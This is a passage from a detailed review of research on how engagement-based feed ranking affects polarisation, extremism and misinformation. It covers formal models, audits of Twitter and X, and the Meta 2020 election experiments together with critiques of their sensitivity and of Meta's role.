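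They add personalisation by giving left-wing and right-wing users separate lists. A click or highlight from the other side counts for only 1 − λ (lambda) of its usual value. At λ = 0 both lists are the same, and at λ = 1 each side's list depends only on that side's own clicks and highlights. Raising λ increases engagement and polarisation, even if everyone is equally likely to highlight. It barely changes misinformation, because it mainly changes who clicks on each article. A right-wing article, for example, loses a click from a left-wing user and gains one from a right-wing user.

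They propose taxing the company for each highlight, which would make a high η less profitable without requiring anyone to decide which posts are false. A company might respond by personalising more to win back the lost engagement, so they suggest that regulators may have to deal with η and personalisation together.

### Checking the prediction against Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" in January 2018 amounted to a large increase in η, and Germano and colleagues compare surveys from before and after it. In Italy they used interviews with 26,558 people between June 2017 and June 2018. After the change, people who relied on the internet to form political opinions became 4.6 percentage points more likely, relative to everyone else, to place themselves outside the moderate centre (95% confidence interval about 1 to 8 points, calculated from the standard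 error). Affective polarisation also rose by 0.067, which is about 0.12 of the measure's standard deviation of 0.57. The paper's text gives this effect as 0.9 standard deviations, apparently by mistake.

A US study compared Facebook users with users of other social media, using surveys of 11,234 people from 2016 to 2019. Facebook users became about 7 percentage points more likely to call themselves "very liberal" or "very conservative", with an interval of roughly 1 to 14 points.

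Because the change reached all of Facebook at once, these comparisons can also pick up the effects of politicians and publishers adapting their posts, but they are less convincing about the cause. Italy held a general election in March 2018, and the shift towards the extremes became statistically significant only from the third month after Facebook's change. Leaving out January to March made the estimates larger, which is evidence against the campaign as the explanation, but not against the election result and its aftermath. The Italian survey also asked only about the internet, not about Facebook specifically. The American data would show the same pattern whether moderates became more extreme or left Facebook faster than other people.

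Even if Facebook's change caused the shift, the extra weight on sharing may not fully explain it. The 2018 formula also gave less weight to interactions between people who weren't friends, which Germano and colleagues count as an increase in personalisation.

### Measuring the parameters on people

D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, including Germano and Gómez, replaced many of the assumed numbers with measured ones in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025). Their model is similar, but each user and each article has one of five positions from extreme left to extreme right.

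They recruited 432 people in the United States and showed them ten articles on each of four topics: gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. All ten articles on a topic covered the same event, came from outlets across the political spectrum and appeared in random order. Participants picked one to read and then reported whether they would like or share it on social media. This gave the team four sets of parameters:

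- *Users' positions.* Participants leaned slightly left overall and clustered towards the two ends.
- *Position bias.* Moving an article up one place made a click 1.09 times as likely. Over ten places this adds up, so the top article gets about 2.2 times as many clicks as an equally appealing one at the bottom.
- *Preference for one's own position.* Participants in the centre chose articles from the centre about twice as often as chance would predict. Those at the extremes chose matching articles about 1.5 times as often as chance.
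- *Highlighting.* After reading, about 50% of participants on the extreme left and 47% on the extreme right would like or share the article, compared with 30% to 40% of the others.

People with extreme views highlighted more, as Germano and colleagues had assumed, but the difference was much smaller than in their formula, where someone in the exact centre never highlights.

D'Ignazi and colleagues ran simulations with these parameters and increasing values of η and λ. Raising either one increased both polarisation and extremism, the average distance of the clicked articles from the centre. Personalisation had the larger effect on polarisation. Full personalisation with no reward for highlights produced more polarisation than a shared list with η at 100. It also produced about as much extremism on gender and vaccination, and more on immigration and climate change.

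The paper's conclusion attributes polarisation mainly to personalisation and extremism to the reward for highlights. In the simulations, however, personalisation had at least as large an effect as the highlight reward on both measures. The small gap in highlighting between people in the centre and people at the extremes may explain this, because extra weight on highlights changes the ranking less when both groups highlight at similar rates.

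A further 1,534 people used lists that did change in response to their choices. Half of the lists were shared and counted only clicks, while the other half were fully personalised with η at 100. In the personalised lists, left-wing and right-wing participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and 15% to 20% less on centrist ones. Extreme-right articles rose from an average place of 7.7 out of ten in the shared lists to 3.2 in the lists for right-wing participants, while centrist articles fell from 2.4 to 5.5. Extremism increased on all four topics, though not significantly on climate change, and polarisation increased on all except gender.

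The experiment shows that this feedback can happen with real people within a few hundred clicks. However, its statistical tests overstate the strength of the evidence because they treat every click as independent, when each participant's choice changed the list shown to the next participant. There were only three lists per topic under each setting. The label "extreme" is also broad, covering outlets that the website Ground News rates "left" or "right" as well as "far left" or "far right", and participants often perceived articles with this label as moderate.

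Both settings changed together, so only the simulations can separate the effect of sharing from that of personalisation. The effect of personalisation depends on people preferring their own side. If they clicked regardless of an article's politics, the separate lists would end up much alike and λ would hardly matter. The effect of η again depends on who highlights, and D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest testing it on Wikipedia, Reddit and Bluesky, where people with extreme views appear to dominate activity less.

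### Three sources of harm, and remedies that conflict

| | Kleinberg and colleagues | Germano and colleagues | D'Ignazi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of harm | The user's own inconsistency | Who chooses to like and share | Personalisation, with sharing adding to it |
| Who bears it | The person scrolling | Everyone who reads the same list | Left-wing and right-wing readers |
| Assumption that carries the result | The reflective side is right | Extreme users highlight more | People prefer their own side, and extreme users highlight more |
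| If it is false | Longer sessions mostly mean better posts | Weight on highlights brings readers closer to the truth | Separate lists look alike, and highlights favour the extremes less |
| Evidence from people | None | Surveys around one change at Facebook | Two experiments, measuring reading only |

All three could be true of the same feed. Impulsive scrolling can harm users whatever the subject, including recipes and football, even if they never like or share a post. The harm from unrepresentative sharing is greatest for political news, and it reaches even people with perfect control over their scrolling. Harm from personalisation requires only that readers prefer their own side, even if they don't scroll impulsively and extremists aren't unusually active.

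A change that reduces one harm can therefore leave another in place or make it worse. If a company stops counting likes and shares and ranks by viewing time, as Kuaishou did when it trained the second version of OneRec, people who share a lot lose their extra influence. But impulsive scrolling inflates viewing time. If the company goes back to likes, which people mostly give to posts they value, it relies less on impulse but gives the most active users more influence over everyone else's feed.

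## Audits: what engagement ranking shows people compared with other orderings

The formal models explain how clicks and shares could be misleading signals for ranking posts, but finding out whether they are requires data from a real feed. Outsiders can gather some of this data through an audit, in which they record the posts a service selects for a user, work out which posts that user would have seen under another ordering, and compare the two sets.

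Audits compare the posts that engagement ranking shows a user with those another ordering would show. An angry feed alone proves little about the ranking, because the user may follow angry people. The usual baseline is the chronological feed, which reflects users' choices of whom to follow but not the company's predictions. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) write in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that critics long suspected YouTube's recommender of leading viewers to extreme channels. Later studies found that viewers often got there through subscriptions and links on other sites.

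Twitter had kept a random group of nearly two million daily users on chronological feeds, which let it compare what they saw with what users on the ranked feed saw. Its study, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), found that the ranking favoured right-leaning news sources. Outsiders can't assign feeds to users, but they can create fake accounts, known as sock puppets, and record what these accounts receive. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) used this method and found that X's default feed, For You, over-represented politicians from parties at the extremes of the political spectrum.

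Automated audits use fake accounts, which have no tastes of their own, so their feeds may not resemble any real person's. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a common criticism that these audits pick up preferences the algorithm has learned from users in general. Unless researchers control for user behaviour, they can't conclude that the algorithm itself favours a kind of content. Audits of real users' feeds avoid some of these problems and let researchers ask the users what they think of the posts.

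### Twitter in February 2023

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 US adults through an online service that pays people to take surveys. All said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. They installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while an overlay hid the page from them. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's data service to fetch the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two feeds mixed in random order. They could take part up to four times between 11 and 27 February, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds.

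The researchers registered their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance, so they could not pick out the most striking of their 26 outcomes afterwards. They departed from the plan in a few ways, such as stopping before the intended 2,000 pairs when they reached their budget. All the results that were significant at the usual 5% level remained significant under a stricter test that accounts for the number of outcomes.

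The supplement to the study gives the answers for political tweets:

| Share of political tweets | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Author expresses at least slight anger | 52% | 62% |
| Author is hostile to political opponents | 37% | 44% |
| Reader places the tweet on the far left or far right | 12% | 18% |
| Reader feels worse about the opposing side | 34% | 38% |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | 60% | 56% |
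| Reader does not want to see tweets like it | 16% | 22% |

The two feeds contained about the same number of political tweets, so the ranking mainly changed which political tweets people saw. Across all tweets, the ranked feed scored 0.47 standard deviations higher for anger and 0.24 higher for both partisanship (distance from the political centre) and hostility to opponents. The ranked feed made readers feel worse about the opposing side by 0.17 standard deviations and better about their own by 0.08.

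These figures are not comparable with the effects that ranking changes typically have on broad attitudes, which are less than 0.05 standard deviations. Here, the standard deviation measures how much the average for tweets in a chronological feed varies between users. These averages vary less than single tweets do, so a given change equals more standard deviations. On the anger scale, which runs from 0 to 4, the rise of 0.47 standard deviations took the average from 0.35 to 0.55. The questions about the two political sides also measured how people felt right after reading a tweet, not what they thought of the other party a week later.

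Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, since companies test rankings partly on whether users come back. Readers did report slightly more happiness, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and 77% of them leaned left. This skew matters less because partisanship, hostility and dislike of the other side rose among both left-leaning and right-leaning users when each group was considered separately. The results were similar when GPT-4 judged the tweets instead of the participants doing so. Another audit from the same period found that people viewed about 30 tweets per session, so the first ten cover only part of a visit. But that audit also found more emotional content in the ranked feed.

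It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from the engagement target, because Milli and colleagues compared two complete feeds, which differed in more than the order of posts. The ranked feeds had about a quarter as many links as the chronological ones. Tweets from Reuters appeared 14 times in the ranked feeds and 532 times in the chronological feeds, which news outlets fill because they post often. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones. During the study, the newsletter *Platformer* reported that Twitter had added code to boost his tweets, which he denied. If the report was right, the audit measured the combined effect of engagement ranking and a special rule for his account.

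The data also come from a ranker that X has since replaced. They predate the company's first code release by a month and its Phoenix ranker by almost three years.

### What people wanted to see

For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. This is their stated preference, as opposed to what they click on. Overall, they wanted 65% of the tweets in the ranked feed and 63% of those in the chronological feed. For political tweets, the ranked feed did worse than the chronological feed, as the table shows, although users still wanted more than half of the political tweets it picked for them.

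Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranked feed nevertheless made people spend more time on the site. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive scrolling predicts this pattern. But stated preferences can mislead too, because someone who enjoys a political fight may not admit it in a survey. The audit can't show how many participants gave the answer they thought they should.

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to simulate a third feed. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets from the two feeds combined, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this feed were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement feed.

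The feed ranked by stated preference was also more one-sided. Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents, and the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as in the engagement feed. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the two feeds. Milli and colleagues warn that ranking by stated preference could reinforce what people already believe, but they do not claim to have observed this.

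Users said yes to more than ten of the available tweets on average, so chance often decided which of the wanted tweets made the feed. In a variant, the researchers broke these ties in favour of tweets that were not hostile to political opponents. This greatly reduced hostility without showing users more from their own side. A company that asks people what they want may therefore have some freedom to pursue a second goal, because many posts satisfy users equally well.

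The researchers had not registered this part of the study in advance, and they could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement. A full-size service might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome. Results may also depend on which groups are involved. On Facebook, Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference showed people less from their own racial or religious group than engagement ranking did, the opposite of the Twitter result for political sides.

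Nobody used the simulated feed, so its effect on retention is unknown. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* provides some evidence from a different setting. It compared recommendations of what people actually wanted with recommendations of what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. If people act on those intentions, a company that cares about retention has a reason to consider stated preferences.

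### Which feed people say they prefer

In a 2026 poll, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, YouGov asked Americans about whole feeds instead of single posts. Overall, 46% preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, more preferred algorithmic feeds (44%) than chronological ones (38%).

These answers seem to conflict with the Twitter audit, where people rated tweets from the two feeds almost equally. Poll respondents chose between two descriptions, and they may have had other reasons to choose "chronological", such as distrust of the companies. They may also have been thinking of the worst posts they remembered. People who prefer one kind of feed may still approve of the other. In an earlier survey, YouGov's *Social Media Preferences*, 76% rated chronological display as good and 48% rated algorithmic display as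 good, so at least 24% rated both as good.

Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that the most frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to appreciate it. People who already like ranked feeds may also use them more. Age is a third explanation, since the same report says that the preference for chronological order is strongly tied to it. In an earlier YouGov poll, 51% of adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds, up from 38% in March 2023, while 30% preferred chronological ones. Older adults preferred chronological feeds by 57% to 16%. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to separate these explanations.

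The people who use a feed most are also the most satisfied with how it works. They produce more clicks and viewing time per person than other users, so a company that judges its ranking by total engagement gives their tastes extra weight.

### Values, replies and the gap between parties

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked whether X promotes posts that express its users' values. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 US users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The study did not measure anger or identify posts that provoke it, although 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) presented the result as a finding about ragebait.

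Participants answered questions about 19 basic values from a psychological theory, among them caring, tradition and security. A browser extension collected their For You feed and their Following feed, which shows posts from accounts they have chosen. A language model trained on human ratings identified the values expressed in each post. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to be promoted to the For You feed. Because the comparison includes only posts from followed accounts, recommendations from strangers can't affect the result, as they could in the Twitter audit. However, the German audit reported in March 2025 that X also ranks the Following feed, though with priority for recent posts. If X already did so in 2024, the study may have missed some posts from followed accounts.

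X's ranking promoted posts about rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and nature. To compare this with what users value, Epstein and colleagues used a rank correlation, which is +1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when they are in opposite orders. For four of the 19 values, X's order from most promoted to most demoted was security, tradition, nature, caring. A user who ranks them caring, nature, security, tradition has a correlation of −0.8 with X's order, and one who ranks them tradition, security, nature, caring has +0.8.

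| Average correlation with users' own values | All users | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values that X promoted | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in the posts users liked | – | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in the posts users reposted | – | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in the posts users replied to | – | −0.07 | 0.06 |

By comparison, the posts available from followed accounts had a correlation of 0.30 with users' values. People chose accounts that broadly shared their values, but the ranking favoured the posts that fitted those values less well. The correlation of −0.15 is weak, but a second, pre-registered study found much the same pattern, with correlations of −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans.

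Users may like posts that don't match their values. Someone who ranks caring above security may still want to read about a burglary in their street. This may be why a ranking can go against users' values on average even though most users, as in the Twitter audit, say they want most of the posts it shows them.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies cause the mismatch. People mostly like and repost posts that fit their values, but they often reply to object. X's 2023 code weighted replies far more heavily than likes. If a user argues with a post about border security, the ranker can predict that the user will reply to similar posts and show more of them. The user may then argue with those too. On this account, the effect is larger for Democrats because the posts they reply to fit their values less well. The posts that attract the most engagement across X also tend to fit Republican values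 better, so Republicans have less to object to.

The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers recorded users' behaviour for only 24 hours and collected 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Only 6.8% of these, about 65, were replies, which is very few for comparing two parties. The researchers also did not test whether replying to a post changes what a user sees next, and they call for experiments that would. Nikita Bier's admission that X knew angry replies brought people more ragebait is stronger support for the first half of the argument, though he said nothing about parties.

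The gap between parties may arise because Epstein and colleagues appear to compare every user with the same list of promoted values. A ranking that favours tradition and security will match conservatives' values better than liberals' even if it treats both groups the same way. Epstein told 404 Media that the gap might reflect a larger supply of right-wing posts or a difference in how the two groups react, but that he did not want to speculate.

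In the 2023 Twitter data in Milli and colleagues' supplement, the ranked feed raised the share of political tweets hostile to opponents by nearly nine percentage points for left-leaning users and three for right-leaning ones. Of the political tweets left-leaning users saw, the share from the right doubled from 8% to 16%, while right-leaning users saw 21% from the left in both feeds. Although these changes were larger for left-leaning users, right-leaning users' feelings about the other side worsened slightly more, by 0.20 standard deviations compared with 0.16.

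Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further than the study when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the study, likes and reposts made up most of the recorded engagement, and they went to posts that fitted people's values. Only replies did not follow this pattern, so a company could reduce the problem by changing the weight on replies and still rank by engagement. X has since changed that weight, and an audit of the current feed could show whether this helped.

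### Changes over time that a snapshot misses

These audits each collected feeds over a few weeks, so they show what the ranking selected during that period. A feedback loop between replies and ranking would have to appear as a change in the same person's feed. Researchers could look for one by creating matched accounts, having half reply to certain posts and the other half like the same posts, and comparing their feeds a week later.

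Measuring effects on attitudes takes even longer. A tweet that makes someone think worse of Republicans may stop having any effect within hours, or the effects of many such tweets may add up. To find out, researchers have to change people's feeds for weeks, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did for seven weeks on X in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

Ranking also changes the chronological baseline. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranked feeds which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the posts available to everyone. On Twitter, 37% of political tweets in the chronological feeds were hostile, compared with 44% in the ranked feeds, so an audit would attribute seven points to ranking. If the share would have been only 30% had Twitter never ranked anything, and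 authors who learned to write for the ranking raised it to 37%, the true effect would be fourteen points.

People also follow accounts they discovered through the ranked feed, and those accounts then appear in their chronological feed too. If the ranking leads them to angrier accounts than they would have found by themselves, the two feeds become more alike and the audit again underestimates the ranking's effect.

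## Experiments run with Meta during the 2020 US election

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta's researchers and 17 academics jointly ran the largest experiments on whether changing people's Facebook and Instagram feeds changes their attitudes. In July 2023 they published three experiments on the feed. One replaced the ranking with chronological order, one removed reshared posts, and one reduced posts from politically like-minded sources.

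Meta recruited participants with an invitation at the top of their feeds. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Prithvi Iyer, 2023) reports that 193,880 people agreed on Facebook, 1.3% of those who saw the invitation there. The changes lasted from 24 September to 23 December, and participants answered surveys before and during this period.

### What changed in the feeds

Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes the first two experiments, which Andrew Guess of Princeton University led. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part in the chronological feed experiment. Those who saw the newest posts first engaged less and spent substantially less time on both services. They spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. In their Facebook feeds, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more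 than two thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half.

The second experiment, also with about 23,000 Facebook users, removed all reshares (posts that a friend, group or Page had passed on from somebody else) from some participants' feeds. Participants with the usual feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average monthly user, and those without reshares spent 64% more, so removing reshares cut time by about 5%. It also greatly reduced the political news people saw and their clicks on partisan news, but it lowered their knowledge of current events by 0.07 standard deviations. Guess attributes this loss to more reshared posts coming from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports clear evidence of the loss among participants, but weaker evidence that it would extend to all Facebook users.

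The third experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), involved 23,377 Facebook users. The researchers used a Facebook model to estimate whether each user leaned left or right, and classified groups and Pages by their audiences' leanings. They then ranked all posts from sources on a participant's own side lower in the feed, including posts unrelated to politics.

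On a typical day, someone with the usual feed saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. Someone with the altered feed saw 255 posts, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Posts from the other side replaced about 16 of the 51 missing like-minded posts, and posts from sources with no clear leaning replaced about 23. The other 12 were not replaced. Time spent did not change significantly, and people became more likely to engage with each like-minded post they still saw.

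| Facebook | Usual feed | Chronological | No reshares | Fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Posts from the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Change in share from untrustworthy sources | – | Up by over two thirds | Down | Down by about 28% |
| Change in time spent | – | Substantial fall | Fall of about 5% | Not significant |

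None of the three changes had a significant effect on affective polarisation. In a blog post comparing the results, Cunningham (2023) reports that every estimate was smaller than 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.03.

### How small an effect they could detect

Between 1978 and 2020, the average gap between Americans' feeling-thermometer ratings of the two parties grew from about 25 points to 50, an increase of 1.08 standard deviations. On that scale, 0.03 standard deviations is about 0.7 points, roughly the gap's average yearly growth.

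The chronological experiment could detect effects as small as 0.032 standard deviations on either service. The reshare experiment's confidence interval implies a limit of about 0.03 to 0.04. Nyhan and colleagues report a limit of 0.019 for their experiment. A plain comparison of two groups that size could detect effects only down to about 0.037, but the researchers also adjusted for participants' characteristics and prior attitudes, which removes much of the variation between people. The 0.019 figure applies to the people who took part. Weighting their answers to represent Facebook users in general makes the estimate less precise, and for the eight main attitude measures taken together, Nyhan and colleagues claim only to rule out effects of 0.12 or more.

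These tests are very sensitive by the standards of survey research, but whether they were sensitive enough depends on how large an effect one should expect. Guess and colleagues wrote that they could rule out effects smaller than those in earlier research, citing an experiment in which Hunt Allcott and others paid people to leave Facebook for a month. Cunningham objects that this experiment found no significant effect on affective polarisation either. It did find a fall of 0.16 standard deviations in a broader index of polarisation, but half of that came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. People who have left Facebook will naturally see less news of that kind.

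A slow effect would also be hard to detect. Suppose the feed had caused the entire national rise in polarisation, about 0.026 standard deviations a year, and a different feed stopped the rise without reversing it. After three months the two groups would differ by about 0.006 standard deviations, a third of the smallest effect any of the experiments could detect. The results are strong evidence against a quick improvement from any of these three changes, but weak evidence about what ten years of the usual feed had already done.

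### Why attitudes did not follow exposure

Political posts made up about 14% of participants' usual Facebook feeds. If the same was true of the 51 like-minded posts that disappeared each day, only about seven of them were political. Participants also kept watching television and talking to their families during an election that was hard to avoid. Nyhan and colleagues add that persuasion is difficult at any time, and perhaps especially during a bitter campaign.

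Some of the changes may also have cancelled each other out. The chronological feed contained fewer insults but more politics and more untrustworthy sources. If insults and misleading stories both make people dislike their political opponents, the average effect could be close to zero even though both matter. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't separate their effects.

Taking posts away may not undo the effect of having seen them. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues only reduced like-minded posts, and they note that an increase might have raised polarisation more than a reduction lowered it. They found no sign that newer Facebook users responded differently, which counts slightly against the idea that long use had fixed people's attitudes. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* reports that researchers who ran a later experiment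 on X also suspected that earlier exposure had lasting effects.

The choice of survey question matters too. In *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (2023), Ravi Iyer, the former Meta employee, and the psychologist Juliana Schroeder argue that a temporary change in one source of information rarely changes general attitudes. They cite an internal Facebook study with a larger sample in which big changes to the ranking had no measurable effect on wellbeing. Its researchers decided they should ask about specific experiences instead. Milli and colleagues did this on Twitter and, unlike the Facebook experiments, found an effect on feelings about the other political side. But if such momentary reactions never add up to a lasting change, they are a reason to worry about unpleasant feeds rather than polarisation.

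Nyhan and colleagues also checked whether the average hid an effect on particular groups, such as people with strong political views or those who saw the most like-minded posts. None of their 272 subgroup estimates was significant after they corrected for the number of tests, although estimates for small groups are less precise.

### No ranking is not the same as a different target

The chronological experiment compared Facebook's ranking with no ranking, so it can't show what would happen if Facebook trained its ranker on something other than engagement, such as what users say they want to see.

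Switching to chronological order also removes a ranker's protections against spam, misleading sources and people who post constantly, which may be why untrustworthy posts became more common. Iyer and Schroeder point out that the result also depends on which posts go into the chronological list. A list of friends' original posts would be very different from one that included all posts from the groups and Pages a user follows. In their view, a chronological feed was never treated as a serious alternative in the internal Facebook documents.

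Facebook had already weakened its 2018 weights, including the one for angry reactions, so the usual feed in this experiment was not a pure engagement feed. The other two experiments kept the ranker but withheld or demoted one kind of post, which is closer to adjusting the existing feed than to ranking for a new goal. Stray, Baker and colleagues later tested several alternative rankings and measured a small fall in polarisation, of about 0.03 standard deviations (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026).

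### The emergency measures

While the experiments were running, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) criticises Guess and colleagues for not reporting these measures, which altered the usual Facebook feed shown to the chronological experiment's control group.

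Bagchi and colleagues used Meta's data on views of links to more than a thousand news outlets. From election day until early March 2021, the share of news views going to outlets with poor accuracy ratings was about 24% lower than before. The drop overlapped with the second half of the experiment.

This mainly affects the finding that Facebook's ranking protects people from untrustworthy sources. The share of posts from such sources was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, so a ranked feed had about 59 for every 100 in a chronological feed of the same length. If the emergency measures had reduced the ranked figure by 24% throughout, the ordinary ranking would have shown about 78, and the difference would be 22% instead of 41%. The measures were in force for only part of the experiment, so the correction should be smaller.

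On this rough calculation, Facebook's ordinary ranking would still have shown fewer untrustworthy posts than chronological order. But the two teams used different definitions. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to poorly rated outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. Comparing views before and after the election also can't separate the effect of the measures from the effect of changes in the news.

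The measures probably made it harder to detect any polarising effect of the ranking. Without them, the control group would have seen more misleading posts, and the chronological feed might have looked better than the ranked one. In the reshare and like-minded experiments, both groups had ranked feeds, so the measures left less harmful material for either change to remove.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that their results might differ if they compared the usual feed with some other ranking. Bagchi and colleagues reply that this caveat doesn't cover a change to the usual feed itself. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, but Meta did not have to register changes to its ranking, and the public still doesn't know exactly when most of the measures took effect. A company that knows it is being studied could in principle improve its feed during the study, though the election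 gave Meta an obvious reason to act apart from the study.

A later paper from the same project has a similar weakness. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed posts by repeat publishers of misinformation from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users. Exposure to these sources fell by about 70%, but attitudes did not measurably change. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the computer scientist Marian-Andrei Rizoiu calls this good science but notes that Facebook users lost only about three of the 250 posts they saw each day. The experiment also removed only sources that Meta's fact-checkers had caught at least twice, and the emergency measures had already cleaned up the feeds.

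But the small amount of material removed can't explain all of the project's results. Other participants deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the election, and even that barely changed their attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) found that removing political adverts also had no detectable effect on polarisation.

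### Meta's part in the research

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) states that the academics had full independence. Meta did not pay them, and they had the final say over the analysis and the text. The company could reject a proposed study only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and could not block publication.

Michael Wagner, a professor the project appointed to observe it, judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission", as he discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. He thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, and that future projects should not copy the model. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, two of the academics, González-Bailón and Lazer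 (2025), dispute the stronger claim that researchers let their industry partners control how they coded their variables.

Meta had more influence over which questions the team could study than over the results. The Facebook experiments relied on Meta's models to classify posts as political or uncivil and sources as left or right, and mistakes in those models could distort the figures for what people saw. Such mistakes matter less for the results on polarisation, which come from comparing the survey answers of randomly assigned groups.

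Meta also influenced how the public heard about the experiments. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that they added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause affective polarisation. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*, academics on the project disagreed with how the company presented the findings. The word "alone" makes Clegg's claim hard to refute, since few critics think Facebook is the only cause. The experiments support the narrower claim that three changes did not measurably reduce polarisation within three months.

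### When only one person's feed changes

The like-minded experiment altered the feeds of about one in 20,000 of Facebook's adult US users. Their friends still found posts through the ordinary ranking and shared them, and politicians and publishers had no reason to change what they wrote for so few people.

If ranking changes what people post, as Clementson argues, experiments on individual users miss that effect. He thinks this explains how their results can be mixed while ranking still damages the supply of information.

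An experiment that changes only some users' feeds could miss most of the effect of engagement ranking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ranking raises polarisation by 0.02 standard deviations through the posts it picks for each user and by 0.20 through what it encourages people to write. Someone with a ranked feed gets both effects, a total of 0.22. Someone switched to a chronological feed still reads what others write for the ranking, so they get 0.20. The experiment measures the difference, 0.02, which would not be statistically significant in most of these studies. If Facebook dropped the ranking for everyone, polarisation might eventually fall by 0.22.

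The experiments can't show whether the second number is large, small or zero, so the argument needs other evidence. There is good evidence that divisive posts are rewarded. In *From hashtags to ballots*, a study of political influencers on Instagram, posts that supported or criticised parties and politicians drew more likes and comments. There is less evidence that people who post respond by changing what they write. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* argues that they do, because they want attention and status and therefore repeat whatever the algorithm rewards. The theory is plausible, and some European parties told Facebook that they had become more negative after it changed its ranking in 2018, but those parties had reason to blame the ranking.

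The influencer study also suggests a limit to how much a new ranking target would change what people post. Adverts tended to reduce likes and comments, yet they appeared in about 31% of the typical influencer's posts, while support for or criticism of political figures appeared in only about 12%. Influencers evidently care about income as well as engagement, and politicians have other goals too, so a new target would change only one of their incentives.

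Cunningham estimates that the total effect of social media on polarisation could be 10 or 20 times what these experiments would measure, allowing for longer exposure and effects on friends and family, among other things. If the true effect in an experiment were 0.03 standard deviations, the total effect would then be 0.3 to 0.6, a large part of the US rise of 1.1 since 1978. But he doubts that social media caused most of that rise, because polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed and many other countries have had no similar increase. Between 1996 and 2012, polarisation also grew fastest among the Americans least likely to be online.

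The growth in polarisation among people who were offline is weaker evidence against Clementson's argument than against a direct effect of feeds, because an attack written to do well on Facebook can also reach people through television. The differences between countries are harder to reconcile with Clementson's argument. If engagement ranking strongly pushed politicians and publishers towards hostility wherever people used it, polarisation should have risen in most countries where Facebook is popular. Ranking could still have made American politics more hostile in recent years, perhaps because two-party competition and partisan cable news make attacks on opponents especially rewarding there.

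## Experiments run without the platforms' cooperation

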